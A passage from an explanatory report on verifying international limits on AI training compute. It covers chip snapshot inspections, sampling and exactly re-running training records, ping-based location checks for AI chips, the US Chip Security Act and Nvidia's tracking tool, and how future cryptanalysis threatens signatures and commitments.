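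2. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
3. For each hash, the prover has to supply a committed training record that leads to those weights.
4. A trusted cluster re-runs segments of the record and checks that they produce the weights the chip logged.

Shavit accepts that a state with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its firmware. The proposal relies on inspectors finding the physical damage that most such attacks leave. They need to find only one altered or incriminating chip per training run.

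Few inspections are needed for very large runs. Take the example of 100,000 chips and a limit of 10^26 operations. If the prover spreads a run of that size over a year, it needs at least 3,170 chips, about 3.2% of the total. With one snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will have logged at least one in a given month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3% chance of exposing the run, and 76 inspections over the year give a 90% chance of catching it:

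1 − (1 − 0.0317 × 0.95)^76 ≈ 0.90

This guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken during the first 10^26 operations contains a model that is still legal. The verifier can fix this by halving the threshold, which doubles the inspections. Smaller runs are much harder to find. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 operations in a world with 10 million chips would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

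The paper proposes a design and reports no experiments, and Shavit acknowledges its gaps. The firmware has to know where in memory the weights are, and nobody has a reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, so some chips would have to be exempt. Most importantly, step 4 needs a way to check records that a well-resourced forger can't fool, a problem Shavit defined but left open.

### What 300 random checks can establish

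The arithmetic is the same as for random chip inspections. If 1% of a record's 10,000 segments are false, 300 random checks catch at least one false segment about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

The number of checks needed to detect false segments depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the length of the run, so a short run needs a larger fraction of its record checked than a long one. Xia and colleagues calculate that in a fine-tuning job of 200 steps, ten random checks have a 41% chance of finding at least one of ten false steps, but only a 5% chance if just one step is false.

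For the 33-day run on 100,000 chips, checking 300 of the 10,000 segments means repeating 3% of the work, which would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips about 99 days. Dividing the run into 100,000 segments and still checking 300 would cut that to about 10 days, but the prover would have to save ten times as many checkpoints. For a model with 500 billion parameters, a checkpoint takes about 6 terabytes if it stores three 4-byte numbers per parameter, so 10,000 checkpoints would take about 60 petabytes.

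*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, reduces storage by drawing samples during the run. After each pass through the data, the scientist publishes the root of that pass's hash tree. A random number generated after publication then determines which segments the verifier will check, and the scientist can delete the rest.

The figure of 95% rests on several assumptions:

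- The prover committed to the record before anyone could know which segments the verifier would pick.
- Re-running a false segment always exposes it.
- At least 1% of the segments really are false.
- The record describes the run that actually took place on the chips.

The third assumption is the most fragile for a compute limit, because the prover decides how to spread its cheating across segments. If 0.1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of catching one, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 checks. If only one of the 10,000 segments is false, 300 checks have a 3% chance of catching it. A prover may be able to hide a large amount of work with few false segments, so random sampling has to be combined with a test that covers the whole record.

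### Proofs of training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) ask that such tests have two properties. *Faithfulness* means the verifier can detect made-up checkpoints. *Uniqueness* means the prover can't find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights.

For uniqueness, the protocol computes the run's random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one document changes both, so the prover can't tailor the data to produce the weights it wants.

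For faithfulness, they use a quirk of training. A model does slightly better on text it has just read than on similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. The verifier measures this as:

memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the claimed training text

In an honest record, the score for each batch of text peaks at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on it, a pattern that made-up checkpoints don't show. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the data in each segment, which adds around 1.3% to the computation used for training.

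Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens and simulated several kinds of cheating. The memorisation test could detect segments where the prover had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. It could not detect extra data, because the verifier doesn't know what text to test. When the prover secretly added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more of a different kind, the weights moved unusually far. The verifier could therefore see which segment to re-run, and re-running it confirmed the cheating. A modest addition in only a few segments would go undetected.

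These results are less reassuring for a treaty, because the low-compute test works best against a prover who skips data and so claims more training than took place. A state evading a compute limit would want to claim less, and the verifier has to rely on re-running to catch that. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the data don't exist when the prover has to commit to them.

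### Why two honest runs differ

Re-running is complicated because the same calculation can give different answers. In the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. But adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format can't hold, so the chip rounds it back to −65,504 and the total is 0.

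A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads, and different GPU models split them differently. Badash and colleagues ran the same four-term calculation on two Nvidia chips and got 0.0020 on an A100 and 0 on an L40S. Timing can affect the result even on a single chip, since delays in fetching data may change which thread finishes first.

These differences build up from one update to the next, so the verifier has to accept a near match. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the recorded and re-run weights at the end of a segment and divide it by the average distance the two runs moved from the starting point. If both moved 10 units and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. The verifier sets a threshold somewhat above the error that honest runs produce. A tighter threshold leaves a cheat less room but makes false accusations more likely, and no setting removes both risks. In a treaty,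 a false accusation could be as damaging as a missed violation.

### Making the re-run exact

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes how to remove the differences between chips' results. The trainer computes in 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each step of the calculation, which removes most of the discrepancies because they start in the last digits. When a value falls almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, however, one chip may round it up and another down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded these borderline values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

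The method is "optimistic" because everyone presumes the trainer is honest until an auditor objects. The auditor repeats the training and builds its own hash tree. If the roots differ, the two sides compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints this takes ten comparisons, and a judge then examines only one segment of the training.

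The method worked on an image model with 23 million parameters and on the fine-tuning of GPT-2. Three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights, and the auditor had to correct its rounding only about 20 to 25 times per update. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The logs for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per update, less than a hundredth of the space needed to save the weights each time. However, the tests used one GPU at a time. Frontier developers also train in 16-bit or 8-bit formats to save time, so the method's 64-bit arithmetic would be a heavy burden for them.

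Another approach is to make every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a library of common training operations rewritten to do this. The company Gensyn used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 H100 GPUs over about a month. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that anyone can repeat any step of the run on a single machine, including an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and get exactly the same bits.

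Open-1B is the best demonstration so far that exact re-running works for a model trained across many machines, but it is small. At the efficiency Donaghy and colleagues report, the whole run used roughly 6 × 10^21 operations, about one seventeen-thousandth of a 10^26 limit. Training was also about five times slower than in standard optimised software. At that rate, the 33-day run would take more than five months, and few states would accept such a delay on all their largest models. Some of the slowdown may be avoidable, since hashing alone added about six seconds to every step and could be moved onto the GPU.

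Hawkeye leaves the prover's software unchanged and gives the extra work to the verifier. Badash and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's chips round and order their sums, then wrote a program that reproduces the results on a CPU. In tests multiplying 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, it matched every result across three chip generations and three number formats. The verifier only has to know which GPU the prover used. Matrix multiplication is most, but not all, of the computation in training. The prover would still need to combine results from separate GPUs in a fixed order, and the analysis would have to be repeated for every other manufacturer's chips.

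### Choosing where to look

If re-runs are exact, a single wrong bit is enough to reject a segment, but the verifier still has to choose which segments to re-run. Xia and colleagues have the prover report the model's error and the size of the weight change at each step. They sample more heavily from steps where these figures look unusual and check some of the rest at random. In their design, the prover seals the record before a public source of random numbers determines the sample, but their prototype generates the random numbers locally.

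The method was tested on the fine-tuning of language models. A prototype with a 7-billion-parameter model rejected a false report during a random audit, and separate tests exactly reproduced 2,100 training steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In two cases where the provider had secretly changed the learning rate, guided audits took 49% and 67% less time than random sampling. But only one of 15 skipped updates fell in the suspicious group, and in that kind of case the guided audit took 38% longer than random sampling. A prover that reports its own figures can also smooth them to avoid suspicion, so the random checks have to be strong enough to work alone.

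Liu and Sharma's system covers the whole record by taking a fingerprint of the weights after every update. It multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the result into a running chain. This takes little time, and a hidden change to the weights must either alter the fingerprint or affect so many weights that an occasional re-run is likely to expose it. The fast version relies on the trainer being unable to forge or reverse-engineer a scrambled program on its own computer. That is a reasonable assumption for the public leaderboard they built, but not when the trainer is a state.

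### Who owns the trusted machines

Most of these experiments let the auditor see everything, so they avoid the hardest part of a treaty, which is that a state would not hand its best model to a rival's inspectors. Xia and colleagues give the auditor the model and the data, Choi and colleagues assume a verifier that keeps secrets, and Gensyn published all of Open-1B.

Shavit suggests a neutral cluster, much like the data centre in Harack's sketch, run by a third party that both sides trust or, if there is none, by both sides together. It would have no outside connection and no permanent storage. It would check the prover's files against the committed hashes, re-run the chosen segments and report "passed" or "failed". It could also run agreed tests on the finished model or on a sample of the training data before erasing everything. The verifier would learn little beyond the result, although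 the prover may have to reveal how far the weights moved between checkpoints so that the verifier can choose which segments to re-run.

The prover must carry its most valuable files into a building that its rival helps to guard. The verifier must trust that the machines inside compute correctly, which depends partly on who made them. Shavit thinks each type of AI chip may need its own cluster, to avoid mismatches between different hardware. If China trains on its own chips, the simplest way to match them is to use the same chips in the cluster, but American officials would suspect that those chips were rigged to approve false records. A method like Hawkeye could help by letting ordinary processors do some of the checking, though more slowly.

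Secure enclaves could substitute for a neutral building. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that records the values passing between blocks of a model's layers, commits to their hashes, and later re-runs selected blocks inside an enclave, so that a customer can audit a proprietary model without seeing it. The blocks are small enough to fit in the enclave's protected memory. But the verifier must trust the enclave's maker and whoever has the machine, so putting the enclave in the prover's data centre would bring back the problems that recomputation was meant to avoid.

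A large practical advantage of the neutral cluster is that the prover doesn't need new AI chips to use it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts partial re-running in a mutually trusted data centre one to five years away. Baker and colleagues also treat it as an option for existing chips, and list small, jointly secured clusters among the things still to be built. They add an open research problem that better hardware won't solve. A prover could design code and data so that the re-run matches even though the record is misleading, and inspectors don't yet have good tests for that.

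## Verifying where chips are

An inspector's count of the chips at a declared site shows only what was there on the day of the visit. A state could pass the inspection and then move 10,000 chips to another site. *Location verification* means remotely checking where chips are between visits. Most work on it has aimed to stop smugglers from taking American chips to China rather than to verify agreements, so nearly all the evidence comes from export control.

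### Timing a signed reply

*Ping-based location verification* limits how far a chip can be from a trusted server by timing a signed reply. The server, called a *landmark*, stands at a known place. It sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so:

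distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal has to go there and back. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds:

300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which cuts the limit to about 1,000 km.

Suppose a company says its chip is in Singapore, and the chip responds to a landmark there within 10 milliseconds. The chip can't be on the Chinese mainland, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore and a round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, or 26 milliseconds through fibre. With several landmarks, the verifier can use the response times to draw a circle around each one, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

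The owner can delay a chip's reply but can't send it early, because the signature depends on a random number that the chip hasn't yet received. Delay can therefore only make a chip look farther away than it is, so an owner who wants to prove that a chip is in Singapore has an incentive to let it reply quickly. Network congestion also only adds delay, so the server can send a hundred pings and use the fastest reply.

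In practice, the guarantee is weakened by the verifier's need to assume a signal speed. A limit based on the speed of light is safe but loose, because internet traffic follows winding cables and waits in routers. A verifier can draw a tighter circle by assuming typical internet speeds, but then a chip with an unusually fast connection will look nearer than it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that an adversary could get such a connection through *dark fibre*, private cable that avoids the usual delays. Even the 1,000 km figure assumes that the signal travels through glass, and a radio link is faster.

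The time the chip takes to sign also affects the measurement, because each millisecond adds 150 km to the chip's apparent distance. The verifier can subtract the expected signing time, but only if it is sure that nobody can make the chip sign faster.

The ping locates the chip's key, which is the same as locating the chip as long as the key exists only inside it. A relay computer in Singapore doesn't help the owner fake the chip's location, because it has to forward each challenge to the real chip and wait for the answer. But if someone extracts the key, as a state with physical possession of the chip may be able to do, a computer at the declared site can use it to answer while the chip runs elsewhere.

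### Satellites, networks and inspectors

The IAPS paper explains why satellite positioning doesn't help verify a chip's location, even though a phone can use it to find its own position to within a few metres. The chip would work out its location from the signals it receives and report the result, so the verifier would depend on signals that the owner can fake. With pings, the verifier times the chip's reply on its own clock.

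| Method | Typical precision | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 3–100 m | Equipment costing about $200 can forge the signals, which may not reach indoors anyway |
| Network topology (nearby phone masts, Wi-Fi routers and networks) | 50–500 m in cities | Depends on insecure public infrastructure and usually needs an added antenna |
| Pings | 10–1,000 km | Needs many well-placed landmarks and a key that stays in the chip |
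| Physical inspection | The exact machine | Needs staff and access, and shows only where the chip was on the day |

IAPS judged the first two methods probably secure enough for owners who are very worried about being caught, such as a closely supervised international company, but not for anyone with a moderate or strong incentive to cheat. A state could defeat the topology method even more easily than a company could, because it can give orders to the firms that run the phone masts and networks.

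An early IAPS estimate was that a software-only ping system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That figure is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the legislation that Congress is considering and covers a system meant to catch smuggling, which IAPS considered much easier than locating any chip anywhere. For the harder problem, IAPS left several issues to later research, including where to put the landmarks.

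In favourable conditions, the precision of pings has been closer to the good end of IAPS's range. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's figure as about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal covers that distance and back through fibre in about a third of a millisecond, so small timing errors matter a great deal.

### What CSET found

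The most thorough comparison of methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods fall into five categories: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes satellites, topology and pings. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that the others all fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

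The researchers then compared the cost-effectiveness of the two remaining methods, inspections and pings. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This makes the result robust to the researchers' uncertainty about the inputs, but it still depends on the assumptions that all the simulations share. The advantage of pings grows with the number of chips, because each extra inspection takes an inspector's time, while an extra ping costs almost nothing.

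CSET's endorsement is cautious. It expects pings to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling that the added cost would deter "unknowable". CSET also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention and which limit their net value. It therefore recommends keeping physical inspections to follow up the leads.

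An AI chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and any of these sales could leave its location unknown. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where every chip is meant to be, however often it changes hands. That body could be the US export control agency (the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS), the chip designers or trusted third parties. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. At first, CSET would let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, and BIS would decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one.

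### Recognising a chip without a stored key

Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on a key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, which a program can measure and use as a *fingerprint*. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) did this through a web browser, telling apart graphics chips of the same model by small variations in the speed of their processing units. It was meant to show how websites could track people's computers.

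Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose using fingerprints in place of signatures. Before a chip is sold, its maker or a regulator would run a fingerprinting program on it many times, each time with a different random number as the *seed*, and record the fingerprints. After the sale, a landmark would send the chip one of the seeds, the chip would run the program, and the landmark would check the fingerprint and how long the reply took. The landmark has to use each seed only once, or the owner could save the fingerprint and move the chip. It also has to keep the recorded fingerprints secret.

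One program makes a GPU's processing units race to add 1 to a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip. A seed decides which thread in each unit takes part and how long it waits before starting, so a new seed produces a new pattern.

The experiment used 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the register, and the other two tested whether a run could be matched to the right chip. A single run found the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%. In a separate test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

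This result is promising, but the sample is very small. The 95% confidence interval for the two-run method's accuracy goes down to 98.5%, and at that rate a check of 100,000 chips would misidentify 1,500 of them. A larger group of chips is also more likely to include two that look alike. Tee and Happel say the method needs tests on far more GPUs, and after transport, restarts and temperature changes.

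Each seed would need eight runs of 2.9 seconds, so registering a chip for weekly checks over five years would also take about 100 minutes of testing before the chip left the factory.

Timing is a harder problem because the program takes 2.9 seconds, hundreds of times longer than the journey the landmark measures. Tee and Happel point out that an adversary might speed up the program and use the time saved to hide a longer journey. Saving 1% would free 29 milliseconds, enough to hide more than 4,000 km at the speed of light, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Before the program could replace a signature, it would need to be much shorter, or its fastest possible time would need to be very well established. An adversary must also be unable to simulate the chip quickly enough to answer for it. Tee and Happel expect that showing this will take repeated attempts to break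 the method, and they suggest developing many different programs so that breaking one would not be enough.

Other fingerprints identify only the model of a chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses the small rounding differences between types of GPU, which also complicate re-running a training record. This method can show that a challenge ran on an approved type of chip, but it can't distinguish two H200s, so it would not detect one being swapped for another.

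### The Chip Security Act

US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require high-performance AI chips to have security mechanisms before export and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

The bill would accept facility inspections, company attestations or ping-based signals, of which pings are the toughest, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department one year to require a mechanism on covered exports. That deadline is short but not unreasonable, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists several checks that governments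 could introduce in about a year.

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that one option in the committee's text is "periodic" audits at the buyer's site, and that "periodic" doesn't mean random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can bring the chips back for the day. Rehman admits to being a lay reader of the bill, but the objection is sound and applies to any treaty that relies on inspections.

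In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, reported in November that Nvidia had privately admitted it can track its chips. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

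Nvidia's conduct since then supports Foster's claim, which would be thin evidence alone because a cosponsor has an interest in the answer. Nvidia will now require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It has given no start date for the requirement. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that Nvidia will also send inspectors to check sites in person. This is close to the combination that CSET recommends, except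 that the company selling the chips is running it. Nvidia has also appointed a compliance chief who will report to the chief executive and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

So it is hard to argue that chips can't be tracked, though it is still fair to say that tracking is untested against a determined opponent.

The Chip Security Act will probably become law, though both chambers still have to vote. Its supporters want to attach it, along with two other measures on chip exports, to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. China protested when the plan emerged in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim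 Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, that the text could appear within days, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Faisal describes the measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. If the final text allows a choice between them, a company could comply with a type of tool that CSET found too insecure, depending on what the Commerce Department accepts.

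R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that attaching the act to the defence bill has cut off debate about it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, which looks weaker given how many GPUs Nvidia's tool already covers. Its stronger argument is that a chip's location doesn't show who uses or controls it. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company, or it might belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. Lawmakers seem to accept this point, because one of the companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, covers Chinese firms' use of chips in foreign data centres over the internet. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia is also implementing new Commerce Department rules on remote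 access.

### The exporter's question

An exporter wants to know whether a chip has ended up in a country where it shouldn't be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, saying that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. According to Transformer, the agency also has very few people for the job. Almost any information would help the agency, and pings are well suited to providing it.

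A coarse location is enough, since a circle 1,000 km across around Singapore settles the matter as well as a street address would. IAPS lists chips that stop reporting, or that report impossible locations, among the things a regulator could investigate. The regulator doesn't have to prove anything from the ping alone, because it can send an inspector, question the reseller or block the next sale.

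Smugglers also have to defeat the check on every chip they sell, and do it cheaply enough to still make a profit. IAPS thinks pings combined with a central register of chips would make large-scale faking impractical for most non-state adversaries. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that honest buyers could use location reports to show that nobody has diverted their chips, which would reduce the burden of complying with export rules.

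### The treaty partner's question

A treaty partner needs to know whether the chips another state declared are still at the declared site, but that state holds the chips and may want to move them. The partner lacks most of the advantages that a chip exporter has.

The first difficulty is precision. A circle with a radius of 32 km, CSET's best case, covers about 3,200 square kilometres, which is larger than Luxembourg. A declared data centre and a secret one could both fit inside it. Even that precision requires a landmark near the site, and therefore on the prover's territory. A landmark in Seoul could at best show that a chip in Beijing was within about 950 km of Seoul, an area that includes Shanghai. The two sides would therefore have to agree on landmarks inside each other's countries and on ways to guard them, so that nobody could secretly move one or alter its clock.

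The prover also controls the network between the landmark and the chip, so it can install the fastest cable available or cut the connection. An exporter can treat a missing reply as a reason to investigate, but a state may have a good reason not to reply, since it may keep its most sensitive data centres off the internet to protect them from spies. A treaty could require replies from such sites, but states would then have to open a channel into the buildings they most want to isolate.

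Location checks by ping also depend on each chip's key staying secret. A smuggler who extracts one key can move only one chip undetected, and the extraction is expensive. A state can afford to extract keys from many chips, and it needs to fool only one verifier. Pings raise the same doubts about who installs the keys that weaken attestation between rivals, and Beijing is suspicious of tracking functions in American chips.

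Between inspections, pings could play a modest role in verifying a treaty. Once inspectors have counted and sealed the chips at a site, regular pings would make it harder to move them far unnoticed. IAPS suggests recording each chip's usual reply time and investigating if it shifts, although a change in the data centre's connections could have the same effect. CSET recommends the opposite arrangement for export control, with pings as the main check and inspections to follow up leads. Under a treaty, inspections would have to come first because they establish which chips the pings refer to.

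*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible within two to four years, but notes its low precision. It also considers adding location checks to flexHEG, a proposed secure processor that would enforce agreed rules on each chip. This would probably take less than a year once such a processor existed. But if the processor were secure enough to trust in a rival's hands, the verifier could govern the chip remotely and would have much less need to know its location.

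## Future cryptanalysis and long-lived keys

Attestation, enclaves, proofs, training records and pings all depend on mathematical problems assumed to be too hard to solve. A state that wants to cheat has easier targets than the mathematics, unless someone makes a new discovery or builds a large enough quantum computer. Such a computer would break the public-key methods in common use. Cryptographers have prepared for this for years, and NIST, the US standards agency, has published post-quantum replacements designed to withstand one. In December 2026, the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use.

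Verification is more exposed to advances in cryptanalysis than most uses of cryptography because its keys and records last so long. A website can change its key in an afternoon, but an Nvidia chip keeps its factory identity key for as long as it works, and two governments might argue about a training record decades after the run.

### Three kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is forgery. Anyone can read a chip's public key in its certificate, and the scheme is safe only because nobody can work out the secret key from it. Anyone who could do this could sign reports in that chip's name without touching the chip, so enclosures and seals would offer no protection. Even if each secret key took a supercomputer three months to work out, a cheat would still get years of use out of it.

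A state could also forge reports by breaking the chip maker's root key, which is used to certify all of its chips. With that single key, the state could certify chips that don't exist. A verifier can limit this attack by recording each chip's public key during an inspection and rejecting reports signed with any other key. The state would then have to break a separate key for every chip it wanted to impersonate.

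The possibility of forgery also helps a state that has been caught. If the state is shown an authentic record of a run above the limit, it can claim that its accuser forged the record, and other countries would have no technical way to settle the matter.

A second harm is that verifiers would accept false proofs. A prover that could solve the hard problems behind most zero-knowledge proofs might produce a valid-looking proof that a run of 5 × 10^26 operations used only 6 × 10^25. Studying the proof later would not reveal that it was fake, because these proofs are private only if a simulator can produce convincing transcripts without knowing any secret.

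Someone may store encrypted data now and read it once the encryption can be broken. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) calls this "harvest now, decrypt later" and says adversaries are already doing it. It calls the matching threat to signatures "trust now, exploit later". Data from an enclave test in the prover's data centre is easy to harvest, because the host can copy the encrypted questions and weights on their way to the GPU. If the host later breaks the key exchange that protected the session, it can read the verifier's questions, even if the enclave worked correctly during the test.

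The harm from future cryptanalysis is hardest to repair when it exposes old secrets. A verifier can stop accepting an old signature scheme at any time, but it can't retrieve encrypted data that an adversary has already recorded. If a state's training data must stay secret for 20 years and changing to new encryption will take five, today's encryption must resist attack for 25 years, because the state will keep sending data under it until the change is complete.

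### What each tool relies on

Today's attestation uses *elliptic-curve* signatures. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. It is easy to add a point to itself k times, even when k has more than a hundred digits, but hard to work out k from the result. The secret key is k and the public key is the result. NVIDIA (2025) specifies the 384-bit curve P-384, together with the hash function SHA-384, for attestation by its networking devices. NVIDIA gives the same pair for several components of its switch systems, including the firmware of the switches that link GPUs. Intel's and AMD's processors also sign their reports with elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break all of these signatures.

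Some zero-knowledge proofs use elliptic curves with a *pairing*, an operation that lets a verifier check a multiplication between hidden numbers. These proofs can be only a few hundred bytes long, but many need a one-time setup that produces public parameters from a secret number. Anyone who recovered that number from the parameters could fake proofs from then on. Other systems rely only on hash functions and need no secret setup, but their proofs are much larger, often tens or hundreds of kilobytes.

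Quantum computers would weaken hash functions far less than elliptic-curve cryptography. The best general quantum method for finding an input that produces a given hash roughly halves the exponent of the number of steps, so attacking SHA-256 this way would still take about 2^128 steps.

| Evidence | What it relies on | What a break would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Signed chip reports and pings | Elliptic-curve signatures and hashes | Forged reports and false locations |
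| Enclave evaluations | The same, plus a key exchange for privacy | Forged results, and later reading of recorded questions and weights |
| Elliptic-curve and pairing-based proofs | Elliptic curves | False proofs; secrets in old proofs usually stay hidden |
| Hash-based proofs | Hash functions | False proofs, but only if the hash itself fails |
| Re-running samples of a record | Hashes, plus a signature showing who made the record | Replacing a segment after learning that the verifier will check it |

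Recomputation, which re-runs a training record, relies less than other verification methods on mathematics that could be broken, because the prover could deliver its commitment in person and both sides could sign for it on paper. A verifier worried about the next few decades would therefore give recomputation more weight than attestation. The verifier would still need other evidence that the record describes what the chips did.

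### Why a commitment can't be safe on both sides

A commitment must hide the data from the verifier and stop the prover from changing the data later. A designer can make either property *unconditional*, meaning that it would hold against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but cannot make both unconditional in an ordinary commitment, where the prover publishes a value and later opens it.

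A toy version shows why. Suppose a state wants to commit to the number of large training runs it made this year, m. It picks a random number r from 0 to 10, calculates 2^m × 3^r, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder. With m = 4 and r = 2:

2^4 × 3^2 = 144 = 6 × 23 + 6

The state publishes 6. Could a rival work out m from it? For every m from 0 to 10, exactly one choice of r gives a remainder of 6, so the published number fits all eleven answers equally well. A rival with unlimited computing power would learn nothing. But the state can exploit the same fact, because m = 7 and r = 3 also work:

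2^7 × 3^3 = 3,456 = 150 × 23 + 6

So the state could commit to four runs and later claim seven, or the reverse. To find the second opening directly, it needs to know that 2^8 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. With numbers this small, anyone can find the exponent 8 by trial. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or points on an elliptic curve, which are meant to make the search infeasible. Finding such an exponent is called the *discrete logarithm* problem, and a quantum computer could solve it.

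The argument holds for any such scheme. If the published value reveals nothing about the content, it must be consistent with every possible content, so a prover with enough computing power can find a second opening. If the value fits only one content, the prover can't later claim a different one, but a rival with enough computing power can find it by trying every possibility.

The size of the committed data also limits the choice. A 32-byte hash can't unconditionally bind a developer to a 6-terabyte checkpoint, because there are far more possible checkpoints than hashes, so many checkpoints share the same hash. Commitments to training records therefore rely on the difficulty of finding a second file with the same hash. For short facts, such as the number of chips at a site, the parties can choose whether binding is unconditional.

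If the parties to an agreement choose commitments with unconditional hiding, a prover could falsify its record decades later. For example, a state that had learned by 2045 to solve the mathematical problem that binding relies on could open a 2027 commitment to any number it liked. If they choose unconditional binding, the prover can never change what it committed to, but a future computer might be able to read the secrets in the verifier's archive.

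Unconditional hiding usually seems the better choice for a treaty. The binding has to hold only until the prover opens the commitment and the verifier checks it, perhaps a year or two, while the secrets may matter for a generation. An agreement that let states leave commitments unopened for decades would lose this advantage. Unconditional hiding also explains why the table shows that the secrets behind old elliptic-curve proofs stay hidden. Many of these proofs use commitments like the one in the toy example, with fresh random numbers mixed in, so a break would let a prover fake new proofs without exposing the weights behind old ones.

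### Evidence logged before a break

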